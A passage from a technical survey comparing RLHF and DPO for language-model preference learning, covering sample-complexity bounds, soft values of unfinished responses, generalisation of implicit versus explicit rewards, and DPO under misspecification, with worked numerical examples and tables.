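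The terms in λ matter when the comparisons don't cover some direction. The RLHF bound is then proportional to Λ_R √(d_R/n + λF²) with Λ_R = 1/√λ, and this expression never falls below F, however many comparisons of the same kind we add.

The published DPO bound contains Λ_P, but its proof produces Λ_P². The square must be correct, because without it the bound would shrink to zero as n grows when λ = 1/n, even if the data contain no information about one of the weights. With the square, a term of order βB² remains in that case.

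The correction also changes how the methods compare when coverage is poor. A coverage number of 10 multiplies the RLHF term by 10 and the DPO term by 100. The RLHF term falls as 1/√n and the DPO term as 1/n, so each method needs 100 times as many comparisons to offset the increase.

The RLHF estimation term does not contain β, so setting β to zero removes the bias without increasing this term, as Nika and colleagues point out. The DPO estimation term grows without limit as β shrinks, so the choice of β has to balance estimation error against bias. For DPO, they choose β = √(d_P/n), which makes both of order √(d_P/n).

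### A numerical comparison

Suppose the reward has 100 features and the policy has 1,000. Ignoring constants, coverage and bias, the estimation terms are as follows:

| Comparisons | RLHF | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = √(d_P/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

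With 10,000 comparisons, RLHF's estimation term is 0.10. DPO's is 1.0 at β = 0.1, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1. DPO's best β is 0.32, which makes its estimation term 0.32 too. At the best β, DPO's term is always √(d_P/d_R) times RLHF's, or about 3.2 times here, so DPO needs ten times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

If β stays at 0.1, DPO overtakes RLHF at a million comparisons. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO seems to do better with very large samples, provided the biases are similar. But in this analysis RLHF can remove its bias, while DPO can't at a fixed β. If KL(π_opt‖π_ref) is 1, the bias at β = 0.1 can be as large as 0.1, about thirty times RLHF's estimation term at ten million comparisons. DPO's faster rate then makes little difference to the unpenalised gap.

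They also conclude that RLHF has the smaller gap when there are fewer comparisons than dimensions, which they describe as the usual case for large language models. This doesn't follow from the bounds, because when n is below d_R, √(d_R/n) is above 1 and the RLHF bound is also larger than any possible gap.

### Why the rates differ

Both bounds start from a squared estimation error of about d/n. The RLHF proof uses the earlier inequality, which bounds the penalised gap by the reward errors under π̂ and π*. This bound is proportional to the unsquared error, so it shrinks as √(d_R/n).

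The DPO proof compares log-probabilities directly, which amounts to using the identity J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*). For loglinear policies with similar weights, this KL divergence grows as the squared distance between the weights. The DPO loss depends on θ through βθ. A squared error of d_P/n in βθ is therefore a squared error of d_P/(β²n) in θ, and multiplying by the β in front of the KL gives d_P/(βn). (A supporting lemma in the paper prints d_P/(βn) for the error in θ, but the final rate is right.)

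However, the identity holds for any policy, including one trained by RLHF. The RLHF proof gets a slower rate because it drops the term −β KL(π*‖π̂), which *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) keeps in its decomposition. Without that term, the bound is too large when errors are small.

If the two methods use the same features, DPO's estimation term is the square of RLHF's, divided by β, so it is smaller when RLHF's term is below β. With shared features, the two rates come from applying different inequalities to the same estimation error, and neither rate is specific to one method.

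### One policy with two bounds

Shi and colleagues make the same point by comparing the algorithms' loss functions. Suppose the policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x, y)), with the same features as the reward. Its implicit reward is βθ·φ(x, y) plus a constant for each prompt. The DPO loss is then the same function of βθ as the reward model's loss is of ω. They conclude that RLHF and DPO have the same sample complexity in this setting, a linear bandit, where the learner makes one decision per prompt. They find a difference only in a token-by-token model with sparse rewards.

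Swamy and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO have the same optima on every dataset when optimisation is exact and the limits on the weights match. Under these conditions, the two theorems of Nika and colleagues give different bounds for the same policy, so the smaller bound applies to both methods.

Shi and colleagues also object to measuring performance by the unpenalised gap, because it includes a bias that even a perfect learner would have. Nika and colleagues take their lower bound for RLHF from an earlier theorem about unpenalised value, and that theorem applies to every method that learns from the same comparisons. DPO therefore can't beat the square-root rate on the unpenalised gap in the worst case, even if its estimation term shrinks faster, because the gap also includes its bias.

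The claim that DPO cannot use a small β also needs qualifying. At β = 0, the DPO loss is log 2 for every policy, so minimising it does not favour any policy. At any positive β, the inequality from the RLHF proof also applies to DPO's implicit reward. It bounds the unpenalised gap by roughly Λ_P √(d_P/n) plus the bias, and this bound does not diverge as β shrinks. The term d_P/(βn) diverges because the squared distance between weights greatly overstates the KL divergence when policies are far apart.

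The size of the weights is the more practical obstacle. With shared features, the difference between θ and the reference policy's weights must equal ω/β, which is 100 times as long as ω when β = 0.01. If the limit B stays fixed while β falls, the policy class eventually excludes π*, and the theorem no longer applies.

Nika and colleagues find a similar difference in training speed. With each gradient step, their bound on the remaining error is multiplied by 1 − 1/n for the reward model and 1 − β/n for DPO, which suggests that DPO needs ten times as many steps at β = 0.1. But if both use the same features, making DPO's learning rate 1/β² times as large makes its weights θ, multiplied by β, follow the same path as the reward weights. DPO then needs no more steps than the reward model, and RLHF still has to train its policy afterwards.

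The difference in dimension still matters despite these objections. If a policy really has 1,000 weights to estimate from the comparisons and a reward has only 100, DPO has a harder estimation problem than RLHF at any β. Loglinear policies do not create that difference by themselves, since DPO could use the 100 reward features if someone knew which ones they were.

### What the orders of magnitude leave out

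Ignoring coverage in the numerical example also leaves out some of the dependence on dimension. The difference between two feature vectors has length at most 2, so the average squared differences along d perpendicular directions add up to at most 4. The smallest is therefore at most 4/d, and when λ is negligible, the coverage number is at least √d/2. This lower bound is 5 for the reward and about 16 for the policy.

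Including these best-case values raises the RLHF term at 10,000 comparisons from 0.10 to 0.5. The DPO term at β = 0.1 rises from 1.0 to 250, using the squared coverage number. The full RLHF theorem also divides by

S_R = 1/(2 + e^(−2F) + e^(2F)),

the source of the exponential factor that such bounds usually include. F must be at least 1 for any response to have a reward of 1, so this multiplies the bound by at least 9.5 and brings it to about 4.8. Neither theorem then guarantees anything at this sample size. The example shows how the terms scale, but it can't predict the gap of a trained model.

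The DPO theorem also requires the sample size n to be at least of order tr(Σ_P†)/(βB²), where the numerator is the sum of the inverses of the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ_P. If the data cover all 1,000 directions, the numerator is at least 250,000. With β = 0.1 and B = 10, the minimum sample size is then at least 25,000, ignoring constants, which is more than the 10,000 comparisons in the example.

The proof uses this threshold to establish the lower bound on the error, and DPO doesn't suddenly fail below it. When there are very few comparisons, the limit on the length of θ already caps the error, so d_P/(βn) overstates it.

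Zhou and colleagues measure coverage more selectively, using a relative condition number. This is the largest ratio, across all directions, of how much responses vary under a policy of interest to how much they vary in the data. A direction that is rare in the data matters little if the policy hardly uses it, whereas Λ grows whenever any direction is poorly covered, even if no good policy depends on it.

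Their constant for DPO grows exponentially in βB, the scale of the implicit reward. This is more informative than an exponential in B alone, because B has to grow as β falls to keep the implicit reward at the same scale.

All these results depend on the loglinear form, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains why it is convenient. The second derivative of the DPO loss has one part that depends on the squared gradients of the implicit reward differences and another that depends on their curvature. For a loglinear policy, the curvature part is zero and the loss is strongly convex on the allowed set of weights, so a small gradient means the weights are close to the best ones. A neural network also has the curvature part, which needs a separate bound.

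### How later work sharpened the rates

Analyses of loglinear DPO have produced three different rates. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) bounds the error in the weights by an amount proportional to √(d/n). According to Zhou and colleagues, its resulting bound on policy quality falls only as n^(−1/4), and they improve this to n^(−1/2). Nika and colleagues' estimation term falls as n^(−1). The last two rates are compatible because Zhou and colleagues measure the policy's loss in expected reward relative to π* without the KL penalty, while Nika and colleagues include the penalty. The unpenalised loss can change in direct proportion to the error in the weights, whereas the penalised gap is flat around its minimum.

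Zhao and colleagues show how the square-root and linear rates fit together. For a penalised gap of δ, they prove that some problems require on the order of

min{ d/(βδ), d/δ² }

observations, if we take a linear reward with d weights and ignore logarithms. The theorem covers β below 1/4 and δ below 1/256. The first expression is smaller when δ is below β. With d = 1,000, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, it is ten million, compared with a billion for the second. The KL penalty makes high accuracy cheaper, whether the learner fits an explicit reward or an implicit one.

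Their first matching upper bounds needed good coverage of every response. For linear rewards, the coverage coefficient in these bounds is the largest value of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ over all responses, where Σ is the covariance of the features under π_ref. A well-designed sampling distribution can keep this coefficient proportional to d, but an ordinary reference policy may not.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the largest value with the average over responses from π*. If the three answers in the toy case share no features, this reduces the coefficient from 100 to about 2.2. The paper's algorithm still needs a number of observations proportional to 1/(βδ), now from a fixed dataset, but it uses pessimism, unlike standard RLHF. The paper also proves that some dependence on how well the data cover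 π* is unavoidable with this KL penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) extends the study of such rates to preferences that need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that an explicit reward model can be the better choice when data efficiency is a main concern. The linear results support this only when the reward needs fewer dimensions than the policy. They give no reason to expect an advantage from two-stage training itself.

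### Deterministic decision processes

Nika and colleagues argue that a large difference in dimension is more likely when a task involves a sequence of decisions. They extend the analysis to deterministic Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine the next state. Annotators compare whole trajectories, and a trajectory's reward is the discounted sum of its step rewards.

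Their DPO analysis works with occupancy measures, which give the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action. The KL penalty compares these measures with those of the reference policy. If they are loglinear with d_M features, the estimation terms keep the same form:

- Λ′_R √(d_R/n) for RLHF,
- Λ′_M d_M/(βn) for DPO.

The primed coverage numbers use feature differences summed over whole trajectories. The derivation relies on determinism because it introduces an unknown value for every state. Along a deterministic trajectory, these values cancel between steps, leaving only the starting state's value. That value also cancels because both trajectories in a comparison start from the same state.

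A simple reward can require a complicated policy. A reward for reaching the exit of a maze may need only one feature, while a good policy has to encode the correct turn at every junction. Here d_M could be much larger than d_R, and RLHF would have the better bound even at DPO's best β.

Text generation is also deterministic in this sense, since adding a chosen token to a given text has only one result. But people don't train language models with the extended loss. It requires the reference policy's occupancy measure, which is hard to compute, and Nika and colleagues suggest treating the resulting term as a hyperparameter. The loss's minimiser may also not correspond to any real policy unless training enforces the constraints that link one state to the next. Nika and colleagues report no experiments with this loss.

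## Whether a reward is easier to learn than a policy

The linear bounds favour RLHF when a good policy has more weights to estimate than the reward. In practice, people often build the reward model and the policy from the same language model, so the two have nearly the same number of weights. Several researchers argue that DPO still has the harder learning problem, because a policy has to build a response token by token, while a reward model only scores the finished response.

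### The value of an unfinished response

A formula for the optimal policy's next token shows what this extra difficulty consists of. Take some prefix p, meaning the first few tokens of a response. The probability that a response from π* begins with p is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r*(y)/β)/Z over all finished responses y that begin with p. Each π_ref(y) in that sum is π_ref(p) times the probability that π_ref would finish p in that particular way. Therefore

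π*(p) = π_ref(p) exp(q(p)/β) / Z,

where exp(q(p)/β) is the average of exp(r*(y)/β) over the ways π_ref would finish p. The number q(p) is the soft value of the prefix. Dividing the probability of p followed by token s by the probability of p gives the next-token rule:

π*(s|p) = π_ref(s|p) exp((q(p, s) − q(p))/β).

For a finished response, q is simply the reward. For an unfinished one, it follows from the soft values one token later:

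q(p) = β log Σ π_ref(s|p) exp(q(p, s)/β), summing over the next token s.

q(p) is close to the average reward of π_ref's completions of p when β is large, and close to the highest reward among them when β is small.

For example, suppose an answer to the question about Australia's capital has two tokens, an opening and a city. The reference policy opens with "It's" or "Surely" equally often. It then names Canberra 90% of the time after "It's" and 10% after "Surely", and otherwise names Sydney. The reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney, whatever the opening, and β = 0.5.

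The soft value of "It's" is 0.95 and that of "Surely" is 0.25, so π* opens with "It's" 80% of the time. A reward model only has to learn that Canberra is better than Sydney, but a policy also has to learn how strongly to favor one opening, which depends on what π_ref tends to write next. If π_ref named Canberra equally often after both openings, π* would not favor either one, even though the reward would be the same.

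The implicit reward of a complete answer doesn't depend on these habits, because the soft values cancel when we add up the log-ratios of its tokens. "It's Canberra" and "Surely Canberra" both have an implicit reward of 0.28. But the first answer gets 0.24 from its opening and 0.05 from its city (the total differs by rounding), while the second gets −0.47 and 0.75. Preference labels only give information about the totals, but learning the policy also requires dividing each total correctly between the tokens.

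Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. They suggest this is why small reward models often work acceptably while small policies do not.

An RLHF policy has to represent the same soft values, but it learns them from its own sampled responses, which the reward model scores. It can use as many of these responses as the computing budget allows, while DPO has to learn the soft values from the human comparisons. By this argument, RLHF has a statistical advantage only if learning the reward takes fewer comparisons than learning the soft values.

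### A two-token example with a sparse reward

At the ICML conference in 2026, Shi and colleagues presented a case where it does. Each response has a first token a and a second token b, and a vector ψ of d features describes each token. Divided by β, the true reward is

w·ψ(a) + u·ψ(a) + ψ₁(b),

where ψ₁ is the first feature. Only k of the weights in w are nonzero, but u can have d nonzero weights.

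Both models receive ψ(a) for the first token and, for the second, a feature vector whose first entry is u·ψ(a) + ψ₁(b). They start with the correct weights on the second token's features, so they have to learn only the weights on ψ(a).

The reward model adds the scores of the two tokens. The second token's features supply the term u·ψ(a), so the only other weights the model needs are those in w. The policy turns the second token's scores into probabilities by normalizing over all values of b. Since u·ψ(a) is the same for every b, it cancels, and the policy has to include it in the first token's score. The policy's correct first-token weights are therefore w + u, which can all be nonzero.

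The theorem bounds the mean squared error of the learned reward differences on the n recorded pairs. With an ℓ1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, the reward model's error is at most of order √(k log d/n). The error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of order d/n in the worst case.

Ignoring constants, DPO's lower bound is greater than the reward model's upper bound only when n is below d²/(k log d). The table below gives the values for d = 1,000 and k = 10. Its third column comes from a second theorem, which bounds the penalised gap of the trained policies.

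| Comparisons | Reward model's error, at most | RLHF policy's gap, at most | DPO's error and gap, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| 2,400 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 14,500 | 0.069 | 0.26 | 0.069 |
| 100,000 | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.010 |

The bounds show that RLHF has lower reward error than DPO up to about 14,500 comparisons. Above that number they no longer rank the two methods, and they don't show that DPO is better, because DPO's column gives only the least error it could have.

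### The narrower result for policies

By the second theorem, the RLHF policy's gap is at most (k log d/n)^(1/4) and DPO's gap is at least d/n, up to constants and coverage factors. DPO's lower bound exceeds RLHF's upper bound only when n is below d^(4/3)/(k log d)^(1/3), which is about 2,400 in the example.

Uneven coverage narrows the range further. The RLHF bound contains a factor of 1/√s, where s is the average squared feature difference in the least covered direction. The DPO bound is divided by the same average in the best covered direction. The table sets both averages to 1. If the average in the least covered direction were 0.01, the range would end at about 110 comparisons. DPO's lower bound applies only above a minimum sample size, which is of order d or more here if the weights have a length of about 1. With 1,000 features, that minimum would exceed 110, so the range would be empty.

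The fourth root probably comes from the proof rather than from RLHF itself. Like Nika and colleagues, Shi and colleagues use the unsquared reward error for RLHF and the squared error for DPO. Using the squared error for both should be possible, because the RLHF policy is loglinear too. This would restore the √(k log d/n) rate and the wider range, although the coverage factors would change.

### How much the sparse construction explains

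An earlier version of the paper also considered a reward model with at most k nonzero weights. Its error is of order (k log d)/n, which is smaller than d/n at every sample size when k log d < d. In the example it is about 14 times smaller, so the advantage would persist above 14,500 comparisons.

This estimator is mainly of theoretical interest. It requires k to be known, and an exhaustive search for the best 10 features among 1,000 would cover about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. The earlier version proves the faster rate for a related construction, but its separation theorem uses only the ℓ1 penalty. Standard results show that ℓ1-penalised regression also reaches the faster rate when the features are not too strongly correlated, so a wider separation may be possible without the search.

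A larger limitation is that the reward model's advantage comes from a penalty that ordinary RLHF does not use. Without the penalty, Shi and colleagues' upper bounds are of order d/n for both the reward model and DPO. Two-stage training therefore has no proven benefit in this example unless the reward model's training favours sparse weights.

The features also supply u to the reward model but not to the policy. If DPO were given u, it could penalise the distance between its first-token weights and u, because the remaining part, w, is sparse. Shi and colleagues prove a bound for this kind of shifted penalty, with the same √(k log d/n) rate. The lower bound for DPO therefore applies when DPO has to learn u from the comparisons.

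The ICML construction also differs from the example of the two openings. Its reference policy has the same distribution over second tokens whatever the first token is, so the dense weights come from the features rather than from the reference policy. In the related construction in the earlier version, the reference policy's distribution over second tokens depends on the first token, which is closer to the original intuition.

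Shi and colleagues tested the practical prediction on PKU-SafeRLHF, using its labels for overall quality and for safety. They trained DPO and a reward model from the same 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, on subsets of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs. Both methods reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label.

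This supports the claim that explicit rewards need fewer labels, but it doesn't show that sparsity is the reason. Nobody knows whether the true reward is sparse in the features of GPT-2, and the reward model had no ℓ1 penalty in the reported setup. The comparison also measured only reward models, not the policies RLHF would train with them. Shi and colleagues say they did little tuning of the training settings.

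### A smaller set of policies to search

Swamy and colleagues offer a more general version of the argument. They start with the puzzle that neither a reward model nor the samples it scores can add information about human preferences beyond what the original comparisons contain. They also prove an equivalence theorem under which RLHF has no advantage when the reward and policy classes match.

One hypothesis is that RLHF does better on tasks with a generation–verification gap, where judging a response is simpler than producing a good one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both. The first stage of RLHF would then find a simple reward, and the second would find the best policy for it. RLHF would effectively search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches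 among all policies.

Suppose the only comparisons are between "It's Canberra" and "It's Sydney", with enough of them to learn the reward difference exactly. A reward model that learns the simple rule "Canberra is better by 1" also applies it after the opening "Surely", and the RLHF policy names Canberra 88% of the time. Suppose instead that a DPO policy has separate logits for the opening and for the city after each opening. Training changes only the choice of city after "It's", because both recorded answers have that opening, so this policy names Canberra 54% of the time.

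A reward model with a separate score for each complete answer would not learn the simple rule either, so the advantage of using a reward model depends on what it tends to learn.

Swamy and colleagues prove that if we restrict the rewards to any set of simple ones, RLHF finds the same policies as maximum likelihood restricted to the policies that are optimal for those rewards. The theorem requires exact optimisation and a policy class that contains those optimal policies. It does not show that neural networks actually restrict rewards in this way.

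### Testing the search hypothesis

Swamy and colleagues measured the gap between the methods by training Pythia models on the TL;DR summarization task and having GPT-4o compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. They used the DPO loss throughout so that differences in loss couldn't explain the results. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as offline DPO and learned from the same human comparisons.

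| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

One pass of DPO used the same number of gradient steps as online DPO from the supervised model, so more training doesn't explain the difference between them.

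Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations, including that redundant samples simply make optimisation easier. If that were so, adding samples should have produced a larger gain than they found: nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

Another possible explanation for online DPO's advantage is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. The TL;DR comparisons include summaries from many policies, so a follow-up experiment used a narrower dataset of samples from the supervised model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO reached 56.8% on this data, and online DPO starting from that policy reached 65.2%. This improvement suggests that data variety is not the full explanation.

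However, the same experiment suggests that the source of the responses matters. Online DPO from the supervised model reached 58.8%, only 2.0 points above offline DPO trained on that model's own samples, compared with a 6.4-point lead on the original data. The labels changed too, so the two differences aren't strictly comparable.

Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's weaker regularization, which Song and colleagues emphasise, contributes to the gap. They doubt it explains the whole gap, partly because their offline and online runs used the same regularizer. But that regularizer constrains only the responses in the training data, which differed between the runs, so the comparison doesn't separate their hypothesis from an explanation based on coverage.

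In best-of-n sampling, reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters selected summaries of nearly the same quality, while a larger policy produced better summaries to select from. Swamy and colleagues infer from this that the reward can be learned with a smaller network than the policy can. Alternatively, the limited number of human comparisons may have constrained all three reward models equally.

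Two tests removed the supposed difference in difficulty between judging a summary and generating one. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and a further round of online DPO won 23.2%, a much smaller gain than before. In the other, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that the model couldn't see. A simple reward model can't compute this without the reference. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO 0.358.

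Swamy and colleagues had predicted both results, which are consistent with the hypothesis, but other explanations also fit. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset of the same size covers them better. For ROUGE-L, a reward model that lacks the reference summary may be inaccurate, and online training with an inaccurate reward model should not help whether or not the hypothesis is true.

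### Implicit rewards on held-out comparisons

The hypothesis also has to explain a difference that appears before any policy training. Lin, Seto and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than an explicit reward model outside the training distribution. Swamy and colleagues also found a difference on held-out TL;DR pairs from the training distribution.

For the 1.4-billion-parameter models, the held-out likelihood of the human labels was 0.593 under an explicit reward and 0.526 under DPO's implicit reward. For the 2.8-billion-parameter models, the likelihoods were 0.610 and 0.545, respectively. Guessing would give 0.5. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward raised its likelihood to 0.567 for the smaller models and 0.598 for the larger ones, which closed only part of the gap.

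Likelihoods depend on the size of the reward differences as well as their signs, so a low likelihood can come from differences that are too small, not only from wrong rankings. Best-of-n selection depends only on rankings, and it put the methods in the same order as the likelihoods did once n was large enough. The explicit reward selected the best summaries, followed by the implicit reward without a reference policy and then DPO's implicit reward.

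Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to complexity, because an implicit reward is defined by a policy and so is as complex as a generator. They also say it remains unclear why generalisation differs.

### Judging without being able to generate

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation based on the difficulty of generation. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one even when its policy almost never produces a correct response.

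The proof constructs a new policy by multiplying the reference probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), leaving the incorrect ones unchanged, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Every correct response then has an implicit reward exactly δ above that of every incorrect one, but the total probability of correct responses rises by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If π_ref solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, then with δ = 1 and β = 0.5 the new policy solves it about seven times in a trillion attempts, even though its implicit reward ranks every correct response above every incorrect one.

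To test whether training can find such a policy, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from Pythia-1B on pairs of vertex orderings in which only the preferred ordering was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new graphs, the explicit reward model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit one 99.3%. The policy that defined the implicit reward generated no correct cycles, even for the training graphs.

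This is strong evidence that an implicit reward doesn't have to be less accurate on tasks where generation is hard. But this task may be unusually favourable. A vertex ordering fails only if two neighbours in the route have no edge between them, so a policy can detect the error at a single token. Many qualities of a summary, such as whether it covers the main point, are harder to judge token by token.

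The soft-value recursion explains how the policy could avoid learning to plan. Suppose correct responses have reward δ and incorrect ones 0, and let P be the chance that π_ref would finish a given prefix correctly. Then

q = β log(1 + (exp(δ/β) − 1)P).

With δ = 1, β = 0.5 and P = 0.001, the soft value q is only 0.003. Prefixes that lead to a correct answer are worth barely more than others, so π* can stay close to π_ref until near the end of the response. With β = 0.05, q for the same prefix is 0.65, and the early tokens matter a great deal.

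The extra difficulty that Shi and colleagues describe is therefore greatest when β is small enough for π* to solve the task. Razin and colleagues' theorem concerns only whether a policy's implicit reward ranks responses correctly, and a policy can do that even if the responses it generates are useless.

### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

Razin and colleagues propose that implicit rewards depend more heavily on the particular tokens in a response. A language model turns the prompt and response into a vector h. An explicit reward is the inner product of this vector with a single learned vector. If training changes only that learned vector, one step on a preference pair changes the reward of another response in proportion to

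⟨h, h_w − h_l⟩,

where h_w and h_l belong to the preferred and rejected responses. A paraphrase of the preferred response usually has a similar h, so its reward rises too, even if it has no words in common with the original.

An implicit reward comes from token probabilities, and training changes a separate output vector for each token. When a paraphrase uses a synonym in a similar context, raising the probability of the preferred token can lower the probability of the synonym. A training step can therefore lower the reward of a response that means the same as the preferred one.

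Their second theorem covers an extreme case in which responses are one token long and the hidden vectors h are fixed, so training changes only the final layer. A training step on one pair then changes the implicit model's output vectors for only the two tokens in that pair. If two tokens never appear in the training data, the difference between their implicit rewards stays at zero, and the model ranks them no better than chance. An explicit reward model eventually ranks a new pair correctly whenever the widest-margin linear separator of the training pairs does.

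The theory in *Unintentional Unalignment* makes the opposite simplification by letting the hidden vectors move, so tokens absent from the data can gain probability. A real model trains both parts, so an implicit reward can generalise to new tokens, which may help or hurt. Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments to check that their prediction still holds.

In a controlled test, researchers trained four language models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement with a statement over four expressing disagreement. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original sentences perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases, explicit rewards were still 100% accurate, while implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time because they almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

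The gap was smaller on ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the general chat in UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical answers. The table gives average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
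| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit rewards had a large advantage when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. Razin and colleagues extend this explanation to the held-out chat pairs, which resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words. When the subject changed, implicit rewards did about as well or better. Explicit rewards therefore don't always generalise better outside the training distribution.

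Two other differences between the reward types did not explain the gap. Explicit rewards use only the hidden vector at the end of a response, while implicit rewards also depend on the vectors at earlier tokens and on a reference policy. The gap remained when Razin and colleagues trained explicit rewards on the vectors from every token, and when they trained implicit rewards without the reference policy. The second result agrees with Swamy and colleagues' finding that removing the reference policy improves the implicit reward but still leaves it worse than the explicit one.

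### Which explanations can both be true

Swamy et al. and Razin et al. disagree about why implicit rewards rank held-out responses less accurately than explicit rewards do. If the reason were that an implicit reward must encode a harder function, it should also have done worse on Hamiltonian cycles and, after training on chat, on mathematics and code. It did slightly better on Hamiltonian cycles and much better on mathematics and code. Reliance on wording therefore fits the evidence better as an explanation for the lower ranking accuracy.

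But sensitivity to wording doesn't easily explain the result for two-word summaries. Using a synonym is one of the main ways these summaries differ, so an implicit reward that depends on particular tokens should still be at a disadvantage. The small gain from online DPO fits the search hypothesis or the better-coverage explanation more naturally. The experiment can't settle the disagreement either, because it compared policies and not the accuracy of their rewards.

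Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may explain why DPO and RLHF policies differ in quality, even if it doesn't explain the accuracy of their rewards. Both explanations can therefore be true in one project. An explicit reward may generalize better from human labels to new wordings, and sampling may then teach the policy to plan without using more labels. Razin and colleagues also object that the sparse construction of Shi and colleagues needs unusual reward models and an estimation method designed for that reward. This objection weakens the construction as an account of ordinary training, but the construction can still show that a statistical advantage is possible.

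How each model handles wording also affects how much coverage a dataset provides. If an explicit reward treats paraphrases alike, a comparison of two responses helps to score many others that annotators never saw. A DPO policy that depends on the exact tokens needs more of those wordings in its data. But generalising through hidden vectors helps only if the vectors reflect what people value, unlike the two features that led a linear reward model to favour "Vienna".

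Experiments with learned judges by Raychev and colleagues showed that more accurate rankings also don't guarantee a better policy. Razin and colleagues measured how far apart the rewards of two responses typically are, after adjusting for each reward model's overall scale. The distance was larger for explicit rewards in every group of tests, which may matter because earlier theory suggests that larger distances speed up policy-gradient training. This can't explain the results of Swamy and colleagues, because online DPO uses only the ranking of the responses, not their rewards.

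## Limited model capacity and the choice of which pairs to compare

Enough labels on every kind of pair would remove most of the problems described so far, as long as the reward model or the policy can represent its target. If it can't, the model is misspecified, and more labels only bring it closer to the best fit it can represent. Which fit is best depends on how often annotators compared each pair.

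Strictly speaking, every language model is misspecified. A model with 10 billion parameters, for example, cannot give each of the roughly 10^51 possible ten-token answers an independent reward. This does no harm if people's preferences are regular enough for the model to represent. Nobody knows how close they come to being that regular, so the examples below use tiny models whose limits are easy to see.

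### DPO as a weighted projection

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan and colleagues interpret minimising DPO's count-weighted sum with unlimited labels as a projection. A reward can be represented as a point with one coordinate for each response, and the implicit rewards of a policy with d parameters form a surface with at most d dimensions. If the true reward lies on that surface and the comparisons determine it, DPO finds it. If the true reward lies off the surface, DPO finds the nearest point on it, and a pair compared ten times as often counts ten times as much towards the distance.

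Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The trained policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

(e^θ, e^(−θ), 1).

Up to a constant, its implicit rewards are (βθ, −βθ, 0), so each kind of comparison calls for a different value of βθ:

- A is worse than B by 1, which requires βθ = −0.5.
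- A is better than C by 1, which requires βθ = 1.
- B is better than C by 2, which requires βθ = −2.

No single value fits even two of these, so DPO's solution is a compromise among them. The table shows the result for β = 1, using exact preference probabilities. Gopalan and colleagues computed the mixed rows with 60 and 30 comparisons, and the other rows follow from the same formulas.

| Comparisons | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward |
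|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 5 A–B, 5 B–C, 50 A–C | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 1.90 |
| 10 of each | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Only A–C | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 |
| Only A–B | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 |
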